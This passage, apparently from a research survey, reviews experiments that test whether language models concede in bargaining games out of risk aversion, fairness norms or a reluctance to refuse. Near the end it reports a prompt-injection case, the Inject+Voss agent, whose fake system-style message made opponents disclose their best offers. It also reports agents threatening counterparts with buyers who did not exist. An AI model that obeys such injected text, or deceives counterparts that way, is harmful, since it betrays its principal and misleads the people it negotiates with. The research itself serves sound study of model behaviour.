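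The experiment would be much more informative with a second version, reworded so that the deal has a 10% chance of collapsing each round instead of losing 10% of its value. A risk-neutral bargainer has a threshold of $54 in both versions, and a fixed penalty for refusing lowers it to $44.40 in both. The square-root bargainer's threshold is $54 when the loss is certain and $48.60 when the deal might collapse. A gap between the two versions would therefore point to caution, or to a habit of exaggerating the risk, rather than to a reluctance to refuse.

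Liang and Xu mention that their patience numbers could represent a risk of breakdown, but did not test this reading. They suggest that future experiments could force some negotiations to end early.

No published experiment appears to have varied a language model's breakdown risk while keeping its other payoffs fixed. The closest is perhaps *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated price negotiations in which the counterpart becomes more likely to walk away if it receives unacceptable offers late in the talks. The risk is real, but it depends on the model's own behaviour, so a tough model faces a higher risk than a soft one. Shah and colleagues wrote six versions of their house sale with different fallbacks and time pressures, but their main measures describe how the offers move and do not give the lowest offer a model would have accepted.

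Models may also respond to a patience number in ways that have little to do with the payoff it represents. Liang and Xu calculated what principals would earn by giving their agents a patience level different from their own. In theory, a reputation for impatience should weaken a bargainer. Yet when the principal's true patience was 0.9, GPT-4o-mini earned on average 278 more as a buyer when its prompt said 0.7, and GPT-5-mini earned 234 more, where profits were typically in the hundreds. No model gained on average from appearing less patient as a seller. Some of the buyers' gain may be luck, because Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results. Agents with a lower number may also have closed sooner and avoided the cost of delay. In either case, experimenters cannot assume that a model treats a number in its prompt exactly as the payoff formula does.

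### Larger numbers

The best evidence on stakes comes from the prisoner's dilemma rather than bargaining. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied all the game's payoffs by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. Before scaling, each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received no penalty and the other player received a penalty of 10.

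If a player cares only about the penalties, multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change its best reply to each action. It also doesn't change any comparison between a certain penalty and a gamble, as long as the numbers measure utility. Han and colleagues note that this prediction holds for a language model only if the stated penalties are its whole utility and the way the numbers are written doesn't affect its choices.

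Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20 each played against themselves, in a total of 10,000 ten-round games across five languages. Cooperation changed substantially with the scale of the payoffs. It often rose in some models and fell in others, so the five-model average described none of them well, and much of the common trend came from Grok.

The scale also changed how the models responded to their assigned characters. Each prompt told the agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more as selfish characters than as cooperative ones. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more as cooperative characters, as one would expect. Neither a refusal cost nor an attitude to risk seems able to explain that reversal.

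The size of the effect also depended on the language. The prompts may explain some of this variation, since the Chinese and Arabic versions listed penalties but told the agent to maximise a reward. Han and colleagues kept these flaws from an earlier set of prompts and treated the five languages as five different tests.

A change in bargaining behaviour with the stakes can have more than one explanation. If a model held out for 78% of a later offer of $600 but only 64% of one of $60, a fixed refusal cost would fit the result exactly. But models behave differently when the amounts are scaled up or down even in a game with no offers to refuse, so the result could also come from how they process numbers of different sizes. Varying the disagreement payoff is a better test because theory predicts a specific change in the threshold.

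The few bargaining experiments that vary the stakes have other problems. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) describes ultimatum games with totals from 2 to 10, each repeated 100 times, to see whether models offer a consistent share. Offers had to be whole numbers, so with a total of 2, a player could offer only nothing, half or everything. A model that preferred to offer 40% would therefore look inconsistent.

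Liang and Xu doubled the retail price from 60 to 120 in some of their negotiations, using only OpenAI's models. The production cost stayed at 30, so the margin on each unit tripled. The main patterns, including high efficiency and slow agreement, persisted, which suggests that they do not depend on one particular margin. But the change raised the profit relative to cost as well as the amount at stake, so the experiment is not a pure test of stakes.

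### Money that nobody receives

Economists usually pay the participants in their experiments so that the choices have consequences. Clarke and Sopher, for example, paid each student double what the student had earned in one of twelve rounds, picked at random. A language model receives nothing, and the dollars in its prompt describe what it should try to get, so one might doubt that they are stakes at all.

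A model can show the pattern of choices called risk aversion only if its choices depend on the payoffs. Bin Tareaf argues that a threshold is evidence of a preference over outcomes only if it exists and moves with the incentive, and only one of the twelve models met both conditions. Most of the others had no attitude to risk to measure. An experimenter should therefore start with final offers and check that the threshold follows the disagreement payoff. If a model accepts the same offers whether it would get 0 or 40 by refusing, changing the odds will show little about its caution.

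Using real money would not solve the problem. If two prompts are identical, a model cannot tell which deal a company will pay for and which is imaginary. Experiments with invented money can therefore be a good guide to real negotiations that use the same wording. The goods and payments in Anthropic's office marketplace were real, but this could affect the Claude agents only through the text they read.

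The prompt's wording may matter more for accommodation than for risk aversion. A trained reluctance to refuse would be present before the model reads any figures, while the importance of money comes largely from the prompt. A refusal cost in dollars therefore depends on how strongly the prompt stresses profit. Suppose a model can get a sure $40 by refusing an offer. Under a mild instruction to do well, it accepts $31, but when told that the principal needs every dollar, it refuses $39. Its refusal cost has fallen from at least $9 to less than $1, although its training has not changed. To compare models on this measure, experimenters would need to give them all the same instruction, and preferably repeat the test with several instructions.

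## Separating fairness norms with lottery, dictator and ultimatum games

A model that tends toward equal splits can look risk-averse or agreeable in a negotiation, because half of the surplus is often less than it could have got. Varying the payoffs of a single negotiation does little to separate these explanations. It is better to give the same model several simple games, each of which leaves out something that one of the explanations depends on.

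### Four roles for one model

A lottery task offers a choice between a sure amount and a gamble. No other player is involved, so neither accommodation nor a fairness norm should affect the answer. In a dictator game, the recipient cannot refuse the split, so the dictator faces no risk. An ultimatum responder also faces none, because accepting and rejecting both have certain payoffs. Only the ultimatum proposer faces both another player and a risk, since the responder may reject the offer.

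Suppose a proposer has $100 to divide and knows that the responder will accept $30 with a probability of 70%, $40 with a probability of 90% and $50 with certainty. A risk-neutral proposer who cares only about its own money should offer $40, because a 90% chance of keeping $60 is worth $54 on average, compared with $49 for offering $30 and $50 for offering $50. A risk-averse proposer with square-root utility should offer $50, but a proposer with a strong fairness norm should too, so we could not distinguish the two from their offers alone.

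The table shows what four kinds of player would do in each role, with all offers in whole dollars. All but the risk-averse player are risk neutral.

| Player | Sure amount as good as an even chance of $100 | Gift as dictator | Lowest offer accepted | Offer as proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about its own payoff | $50 | $0 | $1 | $40 |
| Risk averse (square root) | $25 | $0 | $1 | $50 |
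| Refusal cost of $10 | $50 | $0 | $0 | $40 |
| Fairness norm | $50 | $50 | $31 | $50 |

Only caution changes the lottery choice, and of these four players only the one with a fairness norm gives anything away as dictator. The refusal cost has little visible effect in the ultimatum game, because a responder with nothing to fall back on has little reason to refuse. The final offers with a sure alternative from the previous section are a much better way to measure it.

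Forsythe, Horowitz, Savin and Sefton compared people's behaviour in the dictator and ultimatum games in *Fairness in Simple Bargaining Experiments* (1994). People give less in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse, so fairness alone does not explain generous ultimatum offers. In the averages Bin Tareaf takes from surveys of many experiments, people offer 40% of the money in the ultimatum game and give 28% in the dictator game. The 12-point gap is a rough measure of how much the threat of refusal adds, though the two figures come from different sets of experiments.

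The gap doesn't measure risk aversion, since even the risk-neutral player in the table goes from giving nothing to offering $40. To isolate risk aversion, an experimenter can present the proposer's options as a lottery with no responder: a 70% chance of $70, a 90% chance of $60, or a sure $50. The cautious player takes the sure $50, as it did when proposing, while the player with the fairness norm switches to the 90% chance of $60. If a model's choice changes when the responder is removed, the cause is the other party or the model's doubts about the odds, not its attitude to risk.

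### How a fairness norm makes a responder tougher

The fairness row in the table uses a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. If a player receives x and the other player receives y, the player's utility is

x − α(y − x) if it has less than the other player

x − β(x − y) if it has at least as much

α measures how much a player dislikes having less than the other player, and β measures how much it dislikes having more. The table uses α = 0.8 and β = 0.6. If the proposer offers $20 and keeps $80, accepting is worth 20 − 0.8 × 60 = −28 to the responder. Refusing leaves both players with nothing, which is worth 0, so the responder gives up $20 to avoid the unequal split. It rejects any offer below its threshold of 100α/(1 + 2α), or $30.77.

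A fairness norm therefore raises a responder's acceptance threshold and accommodation lowers it, so the two partly cancel out in a player that has both. A refusal cost of $10 would lower this responder's threshold to $26.92, and an experimenter who saw only that figure might conclude that the responder had a weaker fairness norm.

The formula predicts dictators' gifts less well. Each dollar given away costs the dictator a dollar and narrows the gap by two, so the formula predicts that the dictator gives half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* puts typical human values of β at 0.2 to 0.3, which would mean giving nothing. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) treats utility that rises in proportion to money as unsuitable because it restricts predicted gifts to nothing or half.

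A generous dictator may also care about how much the recipient gets rather than about equality. A standard dictator game cannot distinguish these motives because the recipient gains exactly what the dictator gives up. The experimenter can separate them by letting the recipient gain more than the dictator gives up. For example, the dictator could choose between $50 each and a split of $40 for the dictator and $80 for the recipient. A player who values both parties' dollars equally prefers the second option because its total is higher, while a player who wants equal shares prefers the first.

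### Four models in the same games

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested four models in these roles: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, and two much smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They collected 100 answers per model in each role and compared them with people's choices in earlier research. The responder stated the lowest offer it would accept before it saw any offer.

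The study measured risk aversion with the bomb risk game, in which a player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open. Each opened box earns the same amount, but one of the 100 hides a bomb, and a player who opens it loses everything. Opening k boxes earns an average of k × (100 − k)/100 times the amount per box. This is highest at k = 50, so a risk-neutral player opens 50 boxes, while a risk-averse player with square-root utility opens 33.

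| Model | Gift as dictator, compared with people | Offer as proposer | Lowest offer accepted | Caution in the bomb game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | higher | not higher | lower | more |
| DeepSeek-V3 | higher | not higher | not lower | less |
| Qwen2.5-7B | higher | higher | lower | less |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not higher | not higher | lower | more |

Three of the four models were more generous than people in the dictator game. Risk aversion cannot explain this, because the recipient cannot refuse the offer. The four models' attitudes to risk also differ too much for shared risk aversion to explain how they all behaved.

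GPT-4o gave $50 every time as dictator, and as responder it named $1 as its lowest acceptable offer in all 100 runs. The $1 minimum is not evidence of risk aversion, because the payoffs from accepting and refusing were both certain. It is not evidence of accommodation either, because a purely self-interested model would also accept $1 rather than get nothing. A responder shows accommodation only if it accepts less than it would get by refusing.

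If anything, the result is slight evidence against a reluctance to refuse offers. The models could name any minimum from $0 to $100, and a model with any such reluctance should have named $0. But the models named their minimums in advance, and the reluctance might appear only when a model has to turn down an offer that someone has just made.

Accepting $1 does show that GPT-4o lacks human responders' aversion to getting less than the other player. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, accepting $1 out of $100 requires α to be about 0.01 or less, while giving $50 as dictator requires β to be at least 0.5. These values describe a lopsided fairness norm, with a strong aversion to having more than the other player and almost none to having less. In a negotiation, this norm would produce concessions very like those of an accommodating model.

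A habit of choosing the midpoint could also explain the dictator result. DeepSeek-V3 always opened exactly 50 boxes, and in another game it always contributed exactly half of its money to a shared pot. The fair gift and the risk-neutral number of boxes both fall at the middle of the range. An experimenter could separate risk neutrality from midpoint choice by hiding two bombs, because a risk-neutral player would then open 33 boxes, while a model that picks the middle would still open 50.

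The models' answers also changed significantly in 55% of comparisons when Wang and colleagues replaced the free choice of a number with a list of 21 options. Giving the models a sex, an age or an occupation changed the answers in about 36% of comparisons, and most often when the model played the responder (52%). A threshold measured with one prompt is therefore weak evidence about a model's character.

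### Estimating a model's dislike of inequality

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* estimates the two Fehr–Schmidt parameters for Google's Gemma-7B from its choices in ultimatum games. It reports an α of 0.454, against 0.6 to 1.0 in people, and a β of 0.542, about twice the human figure. The model was thus more averse to being ahead than to being behind, as was GPT-4o.

Neither the estimate of α nor that of β deserves much weight. The paper describes Gemma as accepting any positive offer, but accepting 1 out of 10 requires an α of 0.125 or less. The estimated α is higher, probably because the experiment used smaller totals, where a single unit was already a large share. The estimate of β comes from the model's offers as proposer, which may be generous because of guilt or as an attempt to avoid refusal. The model did not play a dictator game, which would have separated these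 two explanations.

In Bin Tareaf's experiments, Mistral-7B behaved as a simple fairness norm predicts. It offered an average of 51 points out of 100, and its acceptance threshold was 50 when refusing paid nothing. Gemma-2 shows why it is necessary to look at both roles. It offered only 22 points as a proposer, so its refusal of nearly every offer as a responder is weak evidence of an attachment to fairness.

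Qwen2.5-7B made the most generous offers of the twelve models, averaging 60 points. Neither an equal-split norm nor fear of refusal readily explains an offer above half. Accommodation could explain it, but the model may also have confused the share it was offering with the share it was keeping. Keeping 60 would mean offering 40, which is the human average. None of the twelve matched human giving in the dictator game.

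Another way to detect a fairness norm is to tell a model to ignore it. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) assigned models greedy, fair or selfless attitudes and had them divide $10. The responder could refuse four offers, but a fifth refusal left both players with nothing. Across 2,700 games, six models nearly always chose strategies that fitted their assigned attitude, but the divisions were less extreme than Yadav and colleagues expected of greedy or selfless people.

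A pull towards equal shares explains why both greedy and selfless agents held back, whereas accommodation would explain only the greedy agents' restraint. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences tempers extreme behaviour, which is possible, but they did not compare models before and after that training. The greedy agents may also have conceded because the last round was approaching, which gave even a purely selfish agent a reason to settle for less. Pairs of greedy agents still reached a deal in 93.7% of games, although by the researchers' criteria a greedy proposer should want at least 70% of the money and a greedy responder at least 60%, so at least one of them had to accept less than that in each deal.

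### Newer models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) covers 38 games, the widest set so far, and 25 models from seven developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In ultimatum games, Anthropic's models offered 40–50% of the money, close to the human average, while OpenAI's newest models offered less.

The more revealing results come from a game in which players simultaneously demand shares that must fit within the total, like the one Anbarci and Feltovich used with people. Anthropic's models demanded 32–41%. A norm of equal shares would lead them to demand 50%, so they conceded more than fairness required. Two players who each demanded 41% would leave 18% of the money unclaimed. Caution could explain the low demands, since they are more likely to fit within the total, but accommodation could explain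 them too. The newer Claude models also faced only programmed opponents and played each one once, so some of their low demands may have been sensible responses to greedy opponents.

Affonso's measure of risk-taking cannot separate risk aversion from agreeableness. It comes from strategic games such as chicken, in which each player can press on or give way, and both do worst if both press on. Giving way is both the safe choice and the obliging one, so the low scores of 20 of the 25 models (below 0.09) could reflect either trait. A lottery with stated odds and no opponent would have been more informative.

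*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) used lotteries of this kind and found almost no risk aversion in Qwen3-4B, a model that reasons before it answers. When choosing between a sure amount and a gamble, the model switched sharply to the gamble once its average payoff exceeded the sure amount. Models from several developers chose more consistently, and came closer to maximising the average payoff, when they could reason first. If these results hold for larger models, risk aversion in the strict sense is unlikely to explain the concessions of current reasoning models.

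The same model's ambiguity aversion complicates that conclusion. When Tak and colleagues offered it a bet with known 50–50 odds and a bet with unknown odds, it strongly preferred the known odds. In a real negotiation nobody states the risk of breakdown, so a model could be risk-neutral in every laboratory lottery and still back down when facing an unpredictable counterpart.

The model also named lower prices for selling an object than for buying it, whereas people ask more for what they own. A trader with this habit gives money away in both roles, and naming a value involves no gamble. Tak and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may have led models to default to fair prices rather than self-serving ones. They did not test this explanation, but such pricing is the kind of concession that the training hypothesis predicts.

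### Do lottery choices predict bargaining?

No published study appears to report a correlation between a language model's lottery choices and its concessions in bargaining. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* had Gemma play the ultimatum game and a Qwen model choose among gambles, so it cannot link the two behaviours in either model. Tak and colleagues gave one model lotteries, a dictator game and the responder's role in an ultimatum game, but they used the two games to measure how the model's behaviour changed when they induced emotions in it, partly by steering its internal activations.

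Wang and colleagues' results allow a crude comparison. If caution drove generous offers, the models that opened the fewest boxes should have made the highest offers. GPT-4o and Llama were more cautious than people but did not offer more than people did, while Qwen was less cautious and did offer more. Four models are far too few for a conclusion, but the pattern is the opposite of what the risk-aversion explanation predicts.

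A model may not have a stable attitude to risk. Tak and colleagues found that models answering without prior reasoning often break basic rules of consistent choice, such as preferring A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C. Wang and colleagues found more consistency in two models of this type, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The models made 25 decisions about dividing points between two accounts, only one of which would pay out, and their choices were almost perfectly consistent with maximising some utility function. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.980 on the same measure of consistency, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.739 when all 25 decisions came in one prompt.

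The closest evidence on whether simple tasks predict behaviour in more complex ones concerns generosity. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave three models 15 one-off choice tasks, including many ways of dividing money with another player. They then had the models play three games about contributing to a common good, avoiding a shared loss and sharing a limited resource. They used each set of choices to estimate how much weight a model put on its own payoff, the other player's payoff, equality and the environment.

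All three models valued the other player's money about as much as their own in the one-off tasks, but put almost no weight on it in the games. Predictions based on the one-off tasks therefore underestimated how much the models would earn for themselves in the games. Predictions from one game to another were more accurate.

This is a concern for anyone who plans to diagnose bargaining behavior with a dictator game, because a model may be generous when dividing money is the whole task and much less so when there is something to win. A less troubling explanation is that the other player in the games was a program and the prompt disclosed the rule it followed, so a model had little reason to be generous to it.

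Abels and colleagues also found that when the prompt assigned no values, the models' weight on equality was close to zero in both settings. A model that values both players' dollars equally but does not mind inequality has no reason to prefer one division of a fixed sum over another. It might then choose half because half is conventional, so an equal gift in a dictator game is weak evidence of a fairness norm. When a prompt told the models to care only about equality, the estimated weight rose to about 0.98 out of 1, so they could evidently follow a fairness norm but did not apply one by default.

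Affonso similarly found that models that cooperated readily in games such as the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less in bargaining. This is in tension with the results for Anthropic's models, which were the most cooperative and also made low demands. Affonso gives no correlation coefficient that would settle the question.

### Games that the models have read about

Papers and textbooks discuss these games, so a model may repeat a published answer without weighing the payoffs. The two well-known answers for an ultimatum responder are to accept any positive offer, as theory predicts, and to refuse less than about a third, as people customarily do. GPT-4o's answer of $1 matches the theory, while Qwen3-32B's threshold matched the human custom even when the payoffs justified a higher one.

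Bin Tareaf found another apparent case of recitation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players often defect in the last round, when the other side can no longer punish them. In one version, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always more profitable. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, even though it had nothing to gain.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on predicting human behaviour, including choices in economic games. General-purpose models predicted the average choice relatively well but underestimated how much people differ. If a prompt reads like a psychology experiment, a model could easily give the typical human answer instead of its own.

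One remedy is to disguise the game. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports how models played disguised versions of noughts and crosses. One version replaced the board with nine numbers and the winning lines with sets that add up to 15. The models often recognised the original in their written reasoning. With heavier disguises, such as retelling the game as a story, they recognised it much less often, yet most played about as well as before. Disguising a game may therefore be less disruptive than the objection assumes, at least for a game of pure skill, but in a game about sharing money, the story itself may suggest how generous to be.

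Bin Tareaf also asked the twelve models whether they recognised each game, and their answers did not predict how they played. This is mildly reassuring, but a model can reproduce a familiar pattern without being able to identify its source.

Changing the payoffs guards against memorized answers better than changing the story does, because it can make the well-known answer wrong. Even then, a model that is reciting a rule can look accommodating. Qwen3-8B accepted 10 points when refusing would have given it 40, but it may have been applying the rule that a responder should accept anything above zero. A disguised version of the game could present the choice as a supplier's last offer on a contract, worth $94 in profit, when another buyer has already guaranteed $371. The model would have much less reason to recall the rule, so acceptance would be better evidence that it was reluctant to refuse.

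## Changing who the counterpart is and whether the parties talk

An experimenter can keep every payoff fixed and change only the description of the counterpart, calling it a person, another AI model, a copy of the same model or a simple program. The description should not affect a merely cautious bargainer, because a 20% chance of ending with nothing is the same gamble whoever the other party is. It may affect a bargainer that defers to people or cares what they receive.

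### Labels change expectations too

The main difficulty is that a label also affects how a model expects the counterpart to behave. Suppose again that refusing an offer leads to $60 later, or to nothing if the talks break down. The table shows the lowest offer that each of three invented models would accept. In the last two columns, the prompt states that the breakdown risk is 20%.

| Model | Person | Program | Person, risk stated | Program, risk stated |
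|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root utility, expects a 20% risk from anyone | $38.40 | $38.40 | $38.40 | $38.40 |
| Refusal cost of $9.60 with people, none with programs | $38.40 | $48.00 | $38.40 | $48.00 |
| Risk neutral, expects a 36% risk from people and 20% from programs | $38.40 | $48.00 | $48.00 | $48.00 |

When the odds of a walkout aren't stated, the second and third models look identical. Both concede more readily to people, but the third has no tendency to please and does so only because it estimates that people are more likely to walk out.

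The remedy is to script the counterpart and disclose its policy in the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to guess what happens after a refusal. A human counterpart who follows a script may seem implausible, so the prompt can explain that the person chose their replies in advance and that software will carry them out. Abels and colleagues did this in their games, though not to compare labels.

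The test is even simpler when the offer is final and refusing it pays the model a sure $40, because the model's expectations about the counterpart's next move are then irrelevant. If the model accepts $31 from a person but refuses $31 from a program, it could be reluctant to refuse a person, or it could care about the person's gain, since a program has no use for money. Describing the counterpart as a program that bargains for a person helps separate these explanations. A model that cares about the person's gain should also care about the gain of the program's owner, while a model that is only reluctant to refuse a human speaker need not treat this program like a person.

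### Models told who they are playing

No published bargaining experiment appears to have varied the label a language model is given for its counterpart. The nearest evidence comes from other games and mainly shows how strongly a label can affect expectations.

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models play a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is 33. If the others have all worked that out, the best guess is 22, and players who keep repeating this reasoning arrive at 0. Kim told the models that their opponents were either humans, other AI models or AI models "like you". In 21 of the models, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against other AIs.

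A lower guess gives nothing to anyone, so generosity is an unlikely explanation. These models evidently expected AI opponents to reason further than people. The gap is very large (2.58 standard deviations), but it is inflated because Kim calculated it only for the models that had already shown a difference. The other seven models, mostly older or smaller, either didn't clearly distinguish between AI and human opponents or did so irregularly.

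In bargaining, a model that expects an AI responder to accept any positive amount, as textbook game theory predicts, has a selfish reason to offer it less than it would offer a person. The gap between the two offers could easily be mistaken for a difference in kindness.

In the trust game, one player receives $10 and sends some of it to a second player, who gets three times that amount and decides how much to return. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) describes an early experiment in which most models sent more when the prompt said that the second player was human. They may have cared more about a human's earnings or expected a human to return more, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. In the multi-round trust games of *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025), the second player follows one of several fixed patterns.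 Using the same pattern each time would control how the second player responds, but testing the effect of labels such as "human" would also require telling the model which pattern it faces.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested a different label. Two models played 20 rounds of a game in which each receives 10 points per round and can put any number of them into a shared pot. The pot grows by 60% and the players split it equally, so a contributed point returns 0.8 to each player. The researchers told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or, falsely, itself. The table shows how much the average contribution changed when a model was told it was playing itself, for pairs in which both players had the same instructions.

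| Model | Told to favour the common good | Told only the rules | Told to favour its own payoff | Own payoff, reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

The label moved contributions in these pairs by up to three points out of ten, but in opposite directions depending on the instructions. When the prompt gave only the rules, the label moved contributions by half a point or less. Most of the effect in selfish pairs disappeared in a second version, which reworded the prompt, stopped repeating the opponent's identity every round and no longer asked for reasoning first. The repetition may have been a hint. Sonnet 4's responses sometimes mentioned it, once counting a seventh reminder, and raised the possibility that the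 human wanted the model to reconsider its strategy.

A model playing against a copy of itself has a selfish reason to contribute everything if it expects the copy to make the same choice, because each player earns 16 points when both contribute everything and 10 when both contribute nothing. Some models wrote that both players had similar reasoning abilities. "A copy of you" is therefore probably the worst label for detecting deference, unless the prompt also fixes what the copy will do.

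Long and Teplica suggest, as a next step, telling models that they are playing against humans. That comparison would matter most for the agreeableness explanation, because training for helpfulness rewards models for pleasing people.

### How people treat an AI counterpart

Language models learn from human writing, so they may also have picked up how people treat machines. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people bargain over 12 points in groups of three, where any two could settle without the third. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but people made all the decisions. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less. Opening offers gave them 0.73 points less on average. Describing the AI in the instructions as acting for a human made no clear difference.

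The design isolates the effect of the label well, but Godazgar and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show why the label matters. Players may have expected an AI to accept less, or thought it deserved less. The gap hardly changed over ten rounds with the same partners. This is slight evidence against a mistaken expectation, because the supposed AIs were people and experience should have corrected it. But a proposer whose low offer is accepted gets no sign that it was too low.

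Fairness norms can also depend on the label. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, asked people in Britain and the United States how appropriate various choices were in the dictator and ultimatum games. Respondents rated a dictator's offers as less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf, and they considered it more appropriate for a person to reject a machine's offer than a human's.

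A model that had absorbed these norms would refuse more low offers from an AI than from a person, and so would a model that was accommodating only towards people. The sure-alternative test can still distinguish the two models if the counterpart also gets $40 when the model refuses. Refusing then gives both parties the same amount, so a fairness norm gives the model no reason to accept $31 out of $100 from anyone.

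### Where the counterpart's words appear

To test the training hypothesis, an experimenter could deliver the counterpart's offers word for word as tool results, as if the model had checked an inbox, instead of as user messages. This should weaken a habit of pleasing whoever writes the user messages, but it should not affect the model's aversion to ending without a deal. No published bargaining experiment seems to have used this design.

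*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a version of this test for factual questions, in which models receive the same wrong answer as the user's own claim, as the user's report of what a tool returned, or as an actual tool result. A bargaining version would need care because a model has good reason to trust a tool more than a stranger. If the tool result contained the seller's claim that no other bikes were available, the model might believe it more readily and concede for that reason. Offers that contain only a number avoid this problem because they include no claims for the model to believe.

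The same work varies whether the user or a private grader will see the model's response, and asks comprehension questions to check the model's understanding. In a control task, the model chooses between an option that earns points only if the user receives the response and one that earns a fixed number regardless. The best choice depends on the points on offer as well as on who will see the response, so a model can't do well by always picking the first option when the user will see it. A bargaining experiment could similarly tell the model that the counterpart will never learn whether the model refused or the software failed to deliver the offer. Any reluctance to refuse that comes from wanting approval should then disappear.

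Moving a message to a different role has its own effects, which vary by model. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) compares instructions in a genuine system message with the same words as labelled text in a user message. In tool-calling and file-writing tasks, an operator's instruction that came first prevailed less often in the genuine system message than as labelled text, for every model tested. But when the instruction came last, OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed it about 88% of the time as a genuine developer message and only 54–63% of the time as labelled text. Labelling text in the user message as a "message from the seller" therefore cannot substitute for moving it to a different role.

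*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two models favoured the user when they judged a dispute between the user and someone else. Showing a model the verdict of a copy that did not know which party was the user reduced the bias but did not remove it. A similar comparison could easily test whether models also favour the user in a negotiation. One copy of a model would receive an offer as a user message, and another would read the record as an outsider and advise the party that had to answer. If the outsider advised refusal and the negotiator accepted, the likely cause would be their different positions in the conversation.

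Counterparts have already exploited models' confusion about who is speaking. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. One agent, Inject+Voss, sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the message also promised that the sender would not see the answer. The agent was the best in the competition at claiming value. Its opponents gave up information because they mistook its message for an instruction and obeyed it, which need not involve any wish to be nice.

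### A principal who takes part

If models try to please whoever is present, giving them a principal to please might make them tougher. A direct test would compare a model that bargains for itself with one that bargains for a named person, with the same payoffs and the same counterpart. That test also seems to be missing. (It would have to state that the person wants the highest average payoff, or the model might infer from a description of a struggling shopkeeper that it should avoid risks.)

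Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, come closest. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games. In the basic version, the agent had only a written description of its user's preferences. In the others, it could talk privately with a user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, who had to approve the final deal. In each negotiation, both agents ran on the same model, and the counterpart's agent never had a user present.

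An active user raised the agent's payoff by 13.7% on average. The gains were largest in haggling over a single price (35.8%) and in splitting $100 (25.9%), and close to zero in two games about dividing several kinds of goods. The average gain was 7.0% when the user took part only at the start, and there was no gain (−0.3%) when the user replied to everything with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you".

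So the mere presence of a user on its side did not make an agent bargain better. The active user may have helped because agents try to please both parties and a demanding principal restores the balance. A simpler explanation is that the user supplied better targets or vetoed poor deals. The passive user is not a decisive test of sycophancy either, because a user who expresses no wishes gives a sycophantic agent little to go along with.

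Pan and colleagues found that agents' misconduct towards the counterpart, such as threatening to turn to buyers who did not exist, roughly doubled when a user was present. The changes in behaviour persisted when the user was passive. Such misconduct was unrelated to the payoffs, so an agent that sounds more aggressive has not necessarily conceded less.

### Offers without conversation

Removing the conversation is a stronger intervention than relabelling the counterpart. If a model concedes because the counterpart pleads, argues or is pleasant, it should concede less when the two sides can exchange only numbers. Liang and Xu repeated all 2,160 negotiations in their core set with only numbers exchanged, and each model again played both buyer and seller. The table shows five of the nine models.

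| Model | Buyer's share with talk | Buyer's share, numbers only | Rounds with talk | Rounds, numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.8% | 64.1% | 3.40 | 3.52 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 51.3% | 2.43 | 3.63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.4% | 45.9% | 3.11 | 3.24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.9% | 50.2% | 3.31 | 3.31 |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.4% | 91.0% | 3.75 | 3.45 |

Without conversation, buyers' shares rose with two of OpenAI's models and fell with two of Google's. The other five models showed no detectable change. The shift for Gemini 3 Pro may be chance, since a p-value of 0.033 is not unusual among nine comparisons, but the evidence for the other three shifts is stronger (p-values of 0.003 or less).

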